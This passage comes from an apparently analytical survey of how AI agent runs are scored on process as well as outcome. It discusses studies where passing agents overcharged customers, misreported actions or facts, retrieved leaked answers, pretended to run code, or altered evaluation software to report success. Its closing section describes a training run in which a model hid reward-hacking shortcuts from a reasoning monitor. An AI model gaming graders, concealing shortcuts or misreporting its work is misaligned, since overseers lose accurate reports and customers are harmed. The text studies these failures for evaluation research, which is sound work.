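A simpler method, single matching, compares a run with each passing run and keeps the best match. Sahoo and colleagues found that it separated passes from failures better than the merged tree, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.766. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers argue in the tree's favor that single matching needs more comparisons and gives only one number, whereas the tree shows where a run left the known paths and which steps it wasted. In the Astropy example, an agent edited a third file that neither family of solutions touched. If the run did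 go wrong, the tree identifies the eighth step as the point where it happened.

That is a fair defence of the tree as a diagnostic tool. A quadrant analysis also doesn't need the process score to match the outcome as closely as possible. But the Lucky label depends on the process score and a cut-off, and a different scoring method would probably have selected somewhat different runs.

### Does GPT-4o really work better than it scores?

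The most surprising change in the ranking is GPT-4o's rise from eighth by pass rate to third by quality. The quality ranking uses only passing runs, so a weak model could rank high if it passed only when the task was easy or everything went smoothly.

Sahoo and colleagues checked the first possibility by comparing the models only on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. The models ranked in the same order, with GPT-4o still third at 63.8. Across all 47 tasks, they also found no correlation between a task's failure rate and the average quality of its passes. Easy tasks therefore don't seem to explain the result, although the 22 shared tasks don't cover the full range of difficulty.

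To check the second possibility, they averaged the score over every run, including failures. GPT-4o fell from third to fourth, behind Opus 4.6, but only because the score includes 10 points for passing, which favour models that pass more often. Without those points, GPT-4o stayed third, at 49.3 to Opus 4.6's 45.8, because its failing runs also scored relatively well. The finding therefore holds under both checks. GPT-4o seems to follow an orderly process and often fail anyway, so orderly work is not enough for competence.

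A third possibility is that a model benefits when its own runs are in the tree. When Sahoo and colleagues removed each model's runs from its own references, seven of the eight scores fell, by up to 3.8 points. GPT-4o dropped from second to third, its rank in the main results. This is reassuring, but a model could still benefit from the runs of a similar model. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come from the same company and together supplied over a third of all passes, and when one model's runs are removed, the other's remain in the references.

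The 10 points for passing have a larger effect on comparisons between passes and failures. After subtracting them from the passing runs in the table, the average process score hardly differs between passes and failures for Sonnet 4.5 (57.4 and 57.7) or Opus 4.5 (56.2 and 55.5). GPT-4.1's passes score higher than its failures (44.7 and 34.6), but still well below Sonnet 4.5's failures. The score seems to depend at least as much on which model is working as on whether a particular run goes well. Some of the 0.766 AUROC may therefore arise because the two models with the tidiest logs also pass most often.

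With the bonus, a pass also needs only 37 points for process to reach 47, the score that keeps it from counting as Lucky. If passes needed 47 points without the bonus, the average pass by Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-4.1 would count as Lucky.

### P-values that don't fit the sample

Sahoo and colleagues report that the combined score separates passes from failures (p = 0.0017), but none of the four signals does so significantly on its own. In an appendix, they attribute this p-value to the full set of 1,815 runs, which can't be right if the AUROC is correct.

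The test they used, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, depends on the largest gap D between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores. An AUROC can't exceed 1/2 + D − D²/2, so an AUROC of 0.766 requires a D of at least 0.316. With 1,136 passes and 679 failures, the p-value is then at most about

2 × exp(−2 × 0.316² × 1,136 × 679 ÷ 1,815)

which is less than 1 in 10³⁶. A p-value of 0.0017 would fit a sample of around a hundred runs. Coverage and coherence also have the same reported p-value, 0.603, despite having different AUROCs. Such coincidences are common in very small samples, where D can take only a few values, but not in large ones. The p-values probably come from a much smaller sample or from a mistake in the calculation. Runs on the same task are not independent, but this does not explain the discrepancy, because the standard test ignores such dependence.

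The claim that only the combined score is significant is probably wrong. Even the least informative signal, temporal profile, has an AUROC of 0.653, which in a sample of this size would give a p-value of about one in ten billion. The error, if it is one, makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The count of Lucky passes does not use the p-values, so it is unaffected.

### Training on the better passes

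If training on lucky passes teaches a model bad habits, the model should learn more from passes with a good process. Sahoo and colleagues propose a test for future work, which is to train one copy of a model on passes selected for good process and another on an equal number of random passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, using their own process score, TQS.

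TQS combines seven measures computed from the log, using weights the researchers set by hand, and needs no reference runs or judge. The largest weight, 0.30, is on how much more repetitive the tools' output becomes during the run, which they take as a sign that the agent has focused on a small part of the code. An agent stuck in a loop also gets repetitive output, so other measures penalise loops. The next largest, 0.25, is on whether the agent did what it had just written it would do, judged by keywords. The remaining measures reward narrowing the set of files, varying the tools, trying something different after an error, and making the first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through the run.

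The researchers began with 155,144 passing runs by a large Qwen model. They kept 38,382 that were short enough for training and chose sets of 1,024 in several ways, with limits on how many could come from one task. They then trained a smaller Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, on each set and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Runs used for training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.4% |
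| Random passes | 24.8% |
| Shortest passes | 24.2% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Highest TQS, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest scores from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

Every run in these sets had passed its tests, but training on the lowest-scoring ones left the model worse than it was before training. Training on the high-scoring runs improved it, and not simply because they were shorter. The shortest passing runs gave no benefit, and the length-matched set kept most of the gain. Selecting runs with a GPT-4o judge worked slightly better than using TQS. Li and colleagues estimate that judging the eligible runs cost about $2,750, while TQS could score the whole collection for less than a dollar.

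But they trained each model only once. If the standard deviation of 1.5 points from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* applies here, and each model was tested once, two equally good models would differ by 2.8 points or more about one time in five. The advantage of high-scoring runs over random ones could therefore be chance, even before allowing for randomness in training. The 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is much harder to explain by chance. The training experiment on ClawTrack found a difference in the same direction.

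Some of the more specific findings rest on little evidence. Li and colleagues write that good selection helps most on hard tasks, where the model trained on high-scoring runs led the one trained on random runs by 4.5 points. The percentages imply that there were only 45 hard tasks, of which the first model solved three and the second solved one. When they removed the measure of whether the agent's actions matched its stated intentions from the score, training on the runs it selected gave 23.0%, below the result for random runs. They conclude that this measure is especially important, but the low result could also reflect variation between training runs. Preliminary experiments with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model showed no stable differences between the ways of selecting runs.

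The trained models picked up some habits from their training data. The model trained on high-scoring runs averaged 51 steps per task, compared with 58 for the model trained on randomly selected passing runs and 63 for the one trained on low-scoring runs. But it did not learn the error recovery shown in its training runs. The measure of trying something different after an error averaged 0.83 in those runs and only 0.19 in the model's own runs, slightly below the 0.27 of the model trained on randomly selected passing runs.

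High-scoring passes can also contain faulty work. Li and colleagues asked software-engineering students to compare passing runs of the same task without seeing the scores. Each pair appeared in both orders, and where the verdicts were consistent, the students preferred the run with the higher TQS 78.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same pairs, disagreed with the TQS ranking on a task from mypy, a program that checks Python code for type errors. The task was to fix a crash that depended on timing. The agent in the lower-scoring run traced the crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line. In the higher-scoring run, the agent duplicated existing code and left the timing fault in place, but its patch still passed the tests.

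## Is a repeatable success always a competent one?

An agent can pass a task on every run without being competent at it. It may break a rule that the outcome check does not cover, or find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. Such runs tend to get low process scores, so a quadrant analysis puts them among the weak passes, along with passes due to chance.

### Passing while breaking the rules

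To measure how often customer-service agents do this, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation and applied it to the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged every conversation on six yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent's actions comply with company policy?
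- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's direct questions, or explain why not?

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. A pass on the benchmark's own check also counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The gated score is the product of all seven numbers, so a single violation makes it 0 even if the agent passes the benchmark's check.

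| | Pass rate | Gated pass rate | Share of passes disqualified | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

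Even GPT-5 completed at most 24% of tasks without a violation on all four attempts. On the retail tasks, the gate also reversed the ranking of Mistral and Kimi.

Some of the disqualified passes would have caused real trouble. Mistral offered to upgrade a customer's ticket for $69, the customer agreed, and the agent charged $209. The correct price was $209, so the database ended in the expected state and the run passed. Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. In a third run, the customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human.

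In all three cases, the customer or the airline got a bad result that the database did not record. A better outcome check could in principle catch some of these faults, for example by comparing the price the customer accepted with the price charged.

### Violations that recur

Mistral's retail results show that an agent can pass a task on every run and break the rules each time. Mistral passed 46% of the tasks on all four attempts, but it passed only 36% at least once without breaking a rule. So on at least 10% of the tasks, it passed all four times and broke a rule every time. Those tasks would look like some of its most dependable if judged by pass^4 alone.

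In two different airline tasks, Kimi offered to refund the customer to a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking. Both runs passed. This pattern isn't luck, since the agent got the flight change right and would probably treat the next customer the same way.

Other disqualified passes did depend on luck. One customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow agents to cancel. Mistral agreed, but the simulated customer ended the conversation before it acted. The database stayed unchanged, as the check required, and the run passed. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, the run would probably have failed. The disqualified share therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many passes were lucky.

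### Limits of the gate

The gate gives every violation the same weight. In one disqualified run, Kimi said basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that customers may upgrade the cabin. This violation counts as much as overcharging someone by $140. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

Multiplying six checks also produces a strict standard, even if each check is easy to satisfy. If an agent satisfied each check 95% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all six only 74% of the time, compared with 86% for three checks. A disqualification rate of 27% is therefore hard to compare with one from a study that used a different number of checks.

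The judge seems fairly reliable when it reports a violation. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes it had disqualified and agreed with it on 124. Its mistakes included treating an agent's explicit refusal as an approval. But they did not review the accepted passes in the same way, so the review does not show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and if it missed more violations in those than in other models' runs, some of its lead would be an artefact. The judge also had the task's correct answer, which may have made it more likely to fault agents that took an unexpected route.

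The manual review has at least one inconsistency. On the same airline task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that travel insurance can't be added after booking. The reviewers treated this as correct for GPT-5 and as a policy error for Mistral. Mistral's run would still be disqualified for several other violations, but the case shows that even careful readers can disagree about how to interpret a policy.

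### Rules from outside the benchmark

The rules in τ-bench come from an invented airline and an invented shop, while *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules mostly from American regulations. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. For example, if a customer reports an unauthorised payment orally to a bank that requires written confirmation, the bank must tell the customer about the requirement and give the address for the letter. Two agents might file identical disputes even though only one of them gave this notice.

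Each run gets separate verdicts on outcome and process. The outcome verdict covers the final business records. The process verdict combines fixed checks, such as whether events happened in the right order, with a judge that works through a checklist for the task. A run that passes on outcome but fails on process is a "false-pass", another name for a weak pass.

Seven models attempted each task once, for 840 runs. Of these, 582 passed on outcome, but only 116 passed on both outcome and process. The other 466 outcome passes were false passes, which made up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of outcome passes. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied on outcome at 77.5%, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek in 13.3%.

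The study ran each agent only once per task, so it can't directly show whether an agent would repeat its violations. But in banking, 132 of 140 runs had the right outcome, and only 8 of those also passed on process. The other 94% had process faults, spread over seven models, which chance clearly doesn't explain. Either the agents systematically leave something out, or the grader systematically requires something they didn't know about. The second possibility deserves some weight, because the agents received policy instructions but not the full grading specification.

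By the researchers' own standards, the judge appears slightly lenient on balance rather than too harsh. An expert read 120 runs by one of the models and upheld 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts, but rejected 10 of the 33 runs the judge had passed. The team had used these same runs to refine the judge, however, so its accuracy on new runs could be lower.

The choice of rules had a larger effect. Normally the agent in CXBench drafts a request, the customer confirms it, and the software submits it. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, it passed both checks in only 1 of 120 runs, because the grader still penalised direct submission. Without the checks on how the request was submitted, the number rose to 22, close to the 25 in the normal mode. Another rule, about reading a policy summary before checking the caller's authority, comes from an institution's workflow rather than the regulations.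 Agents broke it in 47 of the false-passes, although many of those runs may have had other faults too. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that a false-pass does not establish that anyone broke the law.

Newer models still break rules in runs that succeed. In *BABA-Bench*, where agents act for patients, Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of runs, more than any other model, but broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs. Across all models, 11% of completed runs on light tasks included a violation, compared with 24% on standard tasks and 45% on hard ones. As in the robot study, a stronger agent's successes may look worse partly because they include more hard tasks.

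### Following the procedure and getting it wrong

Good compliance does not guarantee success either. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists for 15 GAIA questions and 5 new ones, and used a judge to measure how much of each checklist three older OpenAI models completed. They gave more weight to steps they considered riskier to skip.

One new question asks how many points all the Formula One drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. To answer it, the agent has to identify the race, find the results, look up the drivers' ages and add up their points. The three models had these results:

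| | Compliance score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong |

GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure most closely but identified the wrong drivers. GPT-4.1 lost marks only because it added up the points itself instead of running code. Adding five small numbers correctly is not luck, but some users, such as banks, may reasonably require code for the calculation.

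Over all 20 questions, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini each gave 8 correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini's average compliance was 80 on the new questions and 70 on the GAIA ones, compared with 40 and 44 for o3-mini. Gritta and colleagues report that o3-mini skipped steps and sometimes pretended to run code, which is a good reason to distrust its answers when nobody can check them. The sample is too small to show whether its correct answers were less repeatable than GPT-4.1-mini's.

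### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Gritta and colleagues wrote new questions because answers to some GAIA questions had leaked online, and agents sometimes retrieved them directly. Kirgis and colleagues collected similar documented cases. Some agents found published solutions to the test they were taking. Others returned fixed outputs that satisfied a programming test, or "reproduced" a scientific result by reading it in the accompanying files instead of running the analysis. A few changed the evaluation software to report success. Kirgis and colleagues grant that such successes show some ability, possibly an important one, but it is not the ability the test was meant to measure.

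*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of exposure during an ordinary web search. The results may name the benchmark or list its question numbers. The agent may find the article the question was based on, which narrows the search considerably. Or it may open a page with both the question and its answer.

A log can show that an agent saw such a page, but not whether the agent needed it to succeed. Comparing questions with and without exposure does not settle this, because the exposed questions may be easier. Blocking the page does not either, because the agent will then search differently.

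Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, get around this with a controlled test called AcquaBench. They used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions usually require the reader to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each agent attempted every question under three conditions:

- Clean: the agent could search only the articles that the benchmark supplies.
- Gold: one of those articles also contained a sentence that stated the answer.
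- Sham: the article contained the same sentence with a wrong answer of a similar type and length.

The sham condition is needed because an extra sentence might change the result for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as by making the article easier to find. If that were the whole effect, a wrong answer would help as much as the right one.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the clean condition, the agent named the wrong people. In the gold condition, a single sentence named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and the agent answered correctly. When the sentence contained a different name, the agent gave that name.

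The overall results were:

| | Clean | Gold | Sham | Gold minus sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The last column shows that the agents' success varied with the answer they were shown. It overstates how much the correct answer helped, because it also includes the harm from the wrong one. Compared with the clean condition, the correct answer raised scores by 11.3 to 18.0 points, and the wrong answer lowered them by 7 or 8.

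Access to the answer also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one in the clean condition, but the two scored almost the same in the gold condition. An evaluator who did not know about the planted sentence would have concluded that they were equally good.

Searching the logs for an answer page works only in simple cases. Luo and Peng tried a detector that looks for a single source containing both the words of the question and the agent's answer. With the planted sentence, it ranked runs that had needed the answer above ordinary successes at least 92% of the time. They then split the answer between two sources, one with the code a film was dedicated to and the other with the name of the person the code stood for. The gold condition still beat the sham by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model, but the detector did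 worse than guessing.

These experiments used fairly small, older models and short-answer questions, and the split version had only 36 questions. Because Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves, their figures do not show how often agents find answers in normal use. A stronger model might rely less on a planted sentence because it can solve more questions without help, or it might be better at finding and combining leaked information.

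### Telling the causes apart

Each way of passing without competence calls for a different test:

| Why the agent passed | Would it pass again under the same conditions? | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It made a fortunate choice | Often not | Repeat the run |
| It broke a rule that the outcome check ignores | Usually | Compare the log with the rules |
| It found the answer | Yes, while the answer remains available | Replace the answer with a matched wrong one |

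Suppose a coding agent fixes a Django bug in ten runs out of ten, and its logs show that it read the project's version history each time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the agent may have copied the developers' fix, or it may only have read the history for background. If the instructions had forbidden the agent to look at later versions, a rule check would be enough to judge the runs. Many instructions do not mention this.

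A tester could replace the fix in the history with a plausible but faulty one. If the agent then submitted the faulty fix, its earlier passes probably depended on copying. If it still submitted a sound one, it could evidently solve the task without the answer. This test is harder to set up than with HotpotQA, because the faulty fix has to look as credible as the real one and the tester has to know where the agent might find the answer. Conclusions drawn from many tasks are also safer than those drawn from one. Luo and Peng point out that their comparison measures an average effect and does not prove what caused success in any single run.

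Whether finding the answer counts as competence depends on the range of tasks considered. A research assistant asked for a film's screenwriter does the job well if it finds the name on a reliable page. But a bug that has never been fixed has no published fix to copy, so an agent's record of copied fixes is weak evidence of how well it would do. The sham results suggest a problem even for the research assistant, since some of the agents repeated a false statement from one article when they could otherwise have answered correctly.

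### When a forbidden-looking path is legitimate

Rule checks depend on the rules being complete and correct. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The agent failed the test as written but came up with a better solution for the customer than the designers had expected. A low process score for such a run would reflect the designers' lack of foresight more than any fault in the agent. The airline might disagree and close the loophole. If the agent stayed within the wording of the policy but defeated its purpose, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent was supposed to follow the wording or the purpose.

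In one of GPT-5's disqualified passes, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 correctly refused, then found a new flight for $186, which the policy allows, and the customer accepted. The task's designers had not considered a new booking, and their check would have failed the run for any change to the database. But the simulated customer's acceptance also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking and the run passed.

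Cao and colleagues call this arguably the best customer service in their collection. They blame the unfulfilled promise on the simulator, but still count the run as a corrupt success because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a human after being told not to. The plan was sensible and the violation was small, but the pass depended on an accident of timing.

Gritta and colleagues recommend a closer look whenever accuracy and compliance diverge, partly because the agent may have found a valid new way to complete the task. The rules may also be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty airline tasks, nine of which had reference answers that conflicted with the written policy. A judge that relies on such an answer could mark an agent down for obeying the policy.

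Incomplete rules probably explain only a minority of the violations in these studies. They could plausibly excuse reading documents in the wrong order or adding five numbers without a calculator, but not charging a customer three times the agreed price. In *BABA-Bench*, the rule that agents broke most often was meant to protect the patient's privacy.

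## Does a process score add anything once outcome and cost are known?

A tester who has run an agent already knows whether each run passed and how much time and how many tokens it used. Scoring the process as well is worth the extra work only if the score helps predict something else the tester cares about, such as whether a patch will keep working in use. Psychologists call this added predictive power incremental validity, and have asked for it in new psychological tests since the 1960s. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, applied the same standard to process scores for agents.

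### Why correlation is not enough

Let T be the visible result of a run, C its cost, S its process score and E a later result that matters. The value that the score adds is

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

where m measures how well the information after the bar predicts E. If the two terms are equal, the tester can do without the score.

A process score can correlate with E and still add no information beyond outcome and cost. Suppose patches from short runs hold up 80% of the time and patches from long runs 40%, and a judge gives high scores to exactly the short runs. The judge's score then predicts which patches will hold up, but no better than the number of steps, which can be counted without a judge. Similarly, the correlation between process scores and success on ClawTrack doesn't show that the process scores were useful, since the evaluators already knew which runs had succeeded.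 The weights in AgentLens were chosen to separate passing runs from failing ones, so they also favour signals that repeat the test result.

### Predicting a hidden result

Yan and colleagues used 158 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but asked agents to write a test instead of a fix. Each agent received a Python project with a known bug, and its test had to fail because of the bug and pass once someone fixed it. The agent could run its test on the faulty code but never saw the fix. Three small Qwen models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 runs.

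The visible result was what happened when the submitted test ran on the faulty code. The test failed, as it should, in 722 runs, passed and so missed the bug in 186, and did not run properly in 232. The agent submitted nothing in 115 runs.

A test can fail on faulty code for a reason unrelated to the fault, which makes it useless. The hidden result was whether the test passed after the developers' fix, passed again when rerun, and still failed when the researchers applied an unrelated change instead. Only 208 of the 722 tests met all three conditions, leaving 514 that a process score might help identify.

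Judge models of several sizes rated every run from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how specific the test was to the bug, and the process score was the average. The judges could read the log but did not see the final test result, the fix or the hidden result. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the hidden result, each time testing it on a project they had left out of the fitting. They measured its accuracy by AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used with AgentLens), which here is the chance that the statistical model ranks a randomly chosen good test above a randomly chosen bad one.

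| Judge | AUC of its score alone | AUC added to outcome and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.642 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.676 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.665 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.728 | 0.050 |

The largest judge's 0.050 means that the model put about five more of every 100 pairs of one good and one bad test in the right order. The 95% interval runs from 0.013 to 0.095. None of the four smaller judges added an amount distinguishable from zero, though they may still have added something. When Yan and colleagues averaged three ratings from the 14-billion-parameter judge, it added 0.021, with an interval that just excluded zero. The evidence is stronger that the largest judge added more than each of the others, by between 0.027 and 0.036.

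A second model family, Gemma 3, showed a similar pattern. The 27-billion-parameter model added 0.049, while the 12-billion-parameter model added only 0.003. Size alone may not explain the difference, since a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time added just 0.010.

### Do simple counts work as well?

Yan and colleagues also gave the statistical model eight facts that a program can extract from the log without a judge. They include how many files the agent read, how many searches and test runs it made, and how long its finished test was. With these counters included, the largest judge added only 0.020. The paper concludes that the counters recover most of what the judge contributes. Its detailed results suggest otherwise:

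| Information in the model | AUC without the judge's score | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Visible result, cost and counters | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Adding the counters to the result and cost raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827, while adding the judge's score raised it to 0.876, so the counters seem to hold little of the information in that score. The judge's score contributed less when the counters were included because they lowered the AUC of the predictions that used it from 0.876 to 0.847. One plausible reason is that the counters relate to good tests differently in each project, so patterns learned from six projects made predictions for the seventh less accurate. On these figures, a tester would do best to use the result, the cost and the judge's score without the counters.

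Among the easily collected measures, cost was the one that helped. When cost was left out, the judge's score added 0.152 to the visible result, so about two thirds of the judge's apparent contribution was already available from cost. A study that compared process scores only with pass/fail results would have made this judge look about three times as useful as it was.

### Where the score helped

The process score helped most for the weakest agent, where outcome and cost were least informative. Together they gave an AUC of only 0.652 on that agent's runs, and adding the largest judge's score raised it by 0.110. For the two stronger agents, outcome and cost already gave AUCs above 0.83, and the same judge's score added 0.020 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero.

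The 722 tests that failed on the faulty code are the closest equivalent to passes in a quadrant analysis. Of those with above-median process scores, 42.0% met the hidden standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest. So successes with weaker processes were less dependable here. Differences between tasks or agents could explain part of this gap, but Yan and colleagues also found 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task, with the same visible result but different hidden results. The judge rated the better run higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same in 11. This is good evidence that the score captured something about the individual run, although the sample is small.

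How much the judge's score helps depends on the decision. If a team had to discard half of the submissions, using the score would keep 97.1% of the 208 good tests, compared with 93.3% without it, a difference of about eight tests. The score made almost no difference when choosing the best of several attempts at the same problem.

These agents and judges are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and writing tests is only one kind of work. Two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the good tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the score would transfer to other projects. The hidden result is also only one of many that might matter, and a maintainer might care more about whether a test is readable. A process score could add less with stronger agents, as it did here, but more with stronger judges.

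### Telling the judge the outcome

People rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, and a language model that knows the outcome may do something similar. Yan and colleagues tested this by having the largest judge rate the same runs again, with one added sentence about what happened when the submitted test ran. The AUC of the judge's score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831.

The judge may be right to do this, because the result is evidence about the quality of the work. But the improvement shouldn't be taken as insight into the process, because combining the original score with the visible result in a simple statistical model gives 0.820, almost as high as the informed judge's figure. When added to a model that included the result and the cost, the score from the judge that was shown the result contributed 0.056, only slightly more than the 0.050 from the judge that wasn't.

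A process score that partly repeats the outcome is especially unhelpful in a quadrant analysis, which is supposed to find runs that passed despite a weak process or failed despite a sound one. The judge will tend to rate passing runs too high and failing runs too low, so the analysis will miss some of these cases. Hiding the final grade from the judge is an easy precaution, though the judge may still be able to tell from the log how the run ended.

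Showing the judge the developers' fix had much less effect, raising the AUC by 0.016, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring for studies such as ClawTrack, where the reference solution informed the rubrics, but a judge might rely more on a reference solution in other kinds of tasks.

### Faults that outcome grading misses

A process score that adds little to overall prediction can still reveal specific faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-service desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then changed one step to create a fault. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, which were compared with 100 correct runs. In one fault type, the agent issues a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. If the customer was owed a full refund, the payment and reply are identical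 to those in the correct run.

One judge, an older Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text for a faulty run as for its correct counterpart and flagged both equally often. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, which could be mistaken for a moderate ability to detect them. Mohammadi therefore recommends "paired discrimination", the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flags. This difference was zero for all four types.

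The same model did much better when it could read every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the extra information. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

Reading the reply is a weak form of outcome grading. A check of the final records, as in τ-bench, would have caught the 125 faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation. The other 175 faults left the records correct, and the step-checking judge caught 134 of them. That count is the better measure of what reading the process added.

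All 41 cases that the judge missed were invented promises in the reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log. The judge checked all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run.

A smaller Llama judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its 99% detection rate looks excellent only if its treatment of correct work is ignored. Faults that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones. When the Qwen model handled 60 requests itself, fixed checks found faults in 13 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those.

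*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers naturally occurring errors on a larger scale, with 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks from four benchmarks. Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, agreeing on 89.1% before they discussed the rest. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake.

| Benchmark | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in unsuccessful runs |
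|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| BFCL, a test of tool use | 3.8% | 31.9% |

Successful runs therefore contain errors that a pass/fail grade doesn't record. The agent may have noticed and corrected many of them, which is a sign of competence, so these percentages don't measure luck.

Judges were only moderately good at finding the errors. The best of 20, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the labels and correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in 65.8% of runs. Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely called steps correct too often. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that calling every step correct would match a little over 60% of the labels. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models matched only 56% and 57%, which is consistent with how little judges of this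 size added in the test-writing study.

Fan and colleagues also used the judges to choose among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA questions. One method took the first attempt that the judge marked as successful, and the other used the step labels to choose among all the attempts marked as successful. All five judges tested did better with the step labels, by 2 to 15 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gains were between one and eight questions. These gains don't establish incremental validity in the sense defined above, because the step labels were added to the judges' predictions of success, which are easier to improve on than known outcomes.

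### When the score becomes a training target

Developers can also use process scores to train agents, but an agent may then learn to get high scores without doing better work. This risk was fairly low in the experiments that selected existing runs for training by AgentLens-style measures or ClawTrack scores, because the agents that produced those runs had not been aiming for high scores. Rewarding or penalising an agent for its score during training shapes what it writes and does much more directly.

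*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for shortcuts, meaning solutions that satisfy the grader without properly solving the problem, in a training run where the grading had access to the model's written reasoning and so put direct pressure on what the model wrote. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

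If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour had become worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that grading the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. Google's example comes from a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

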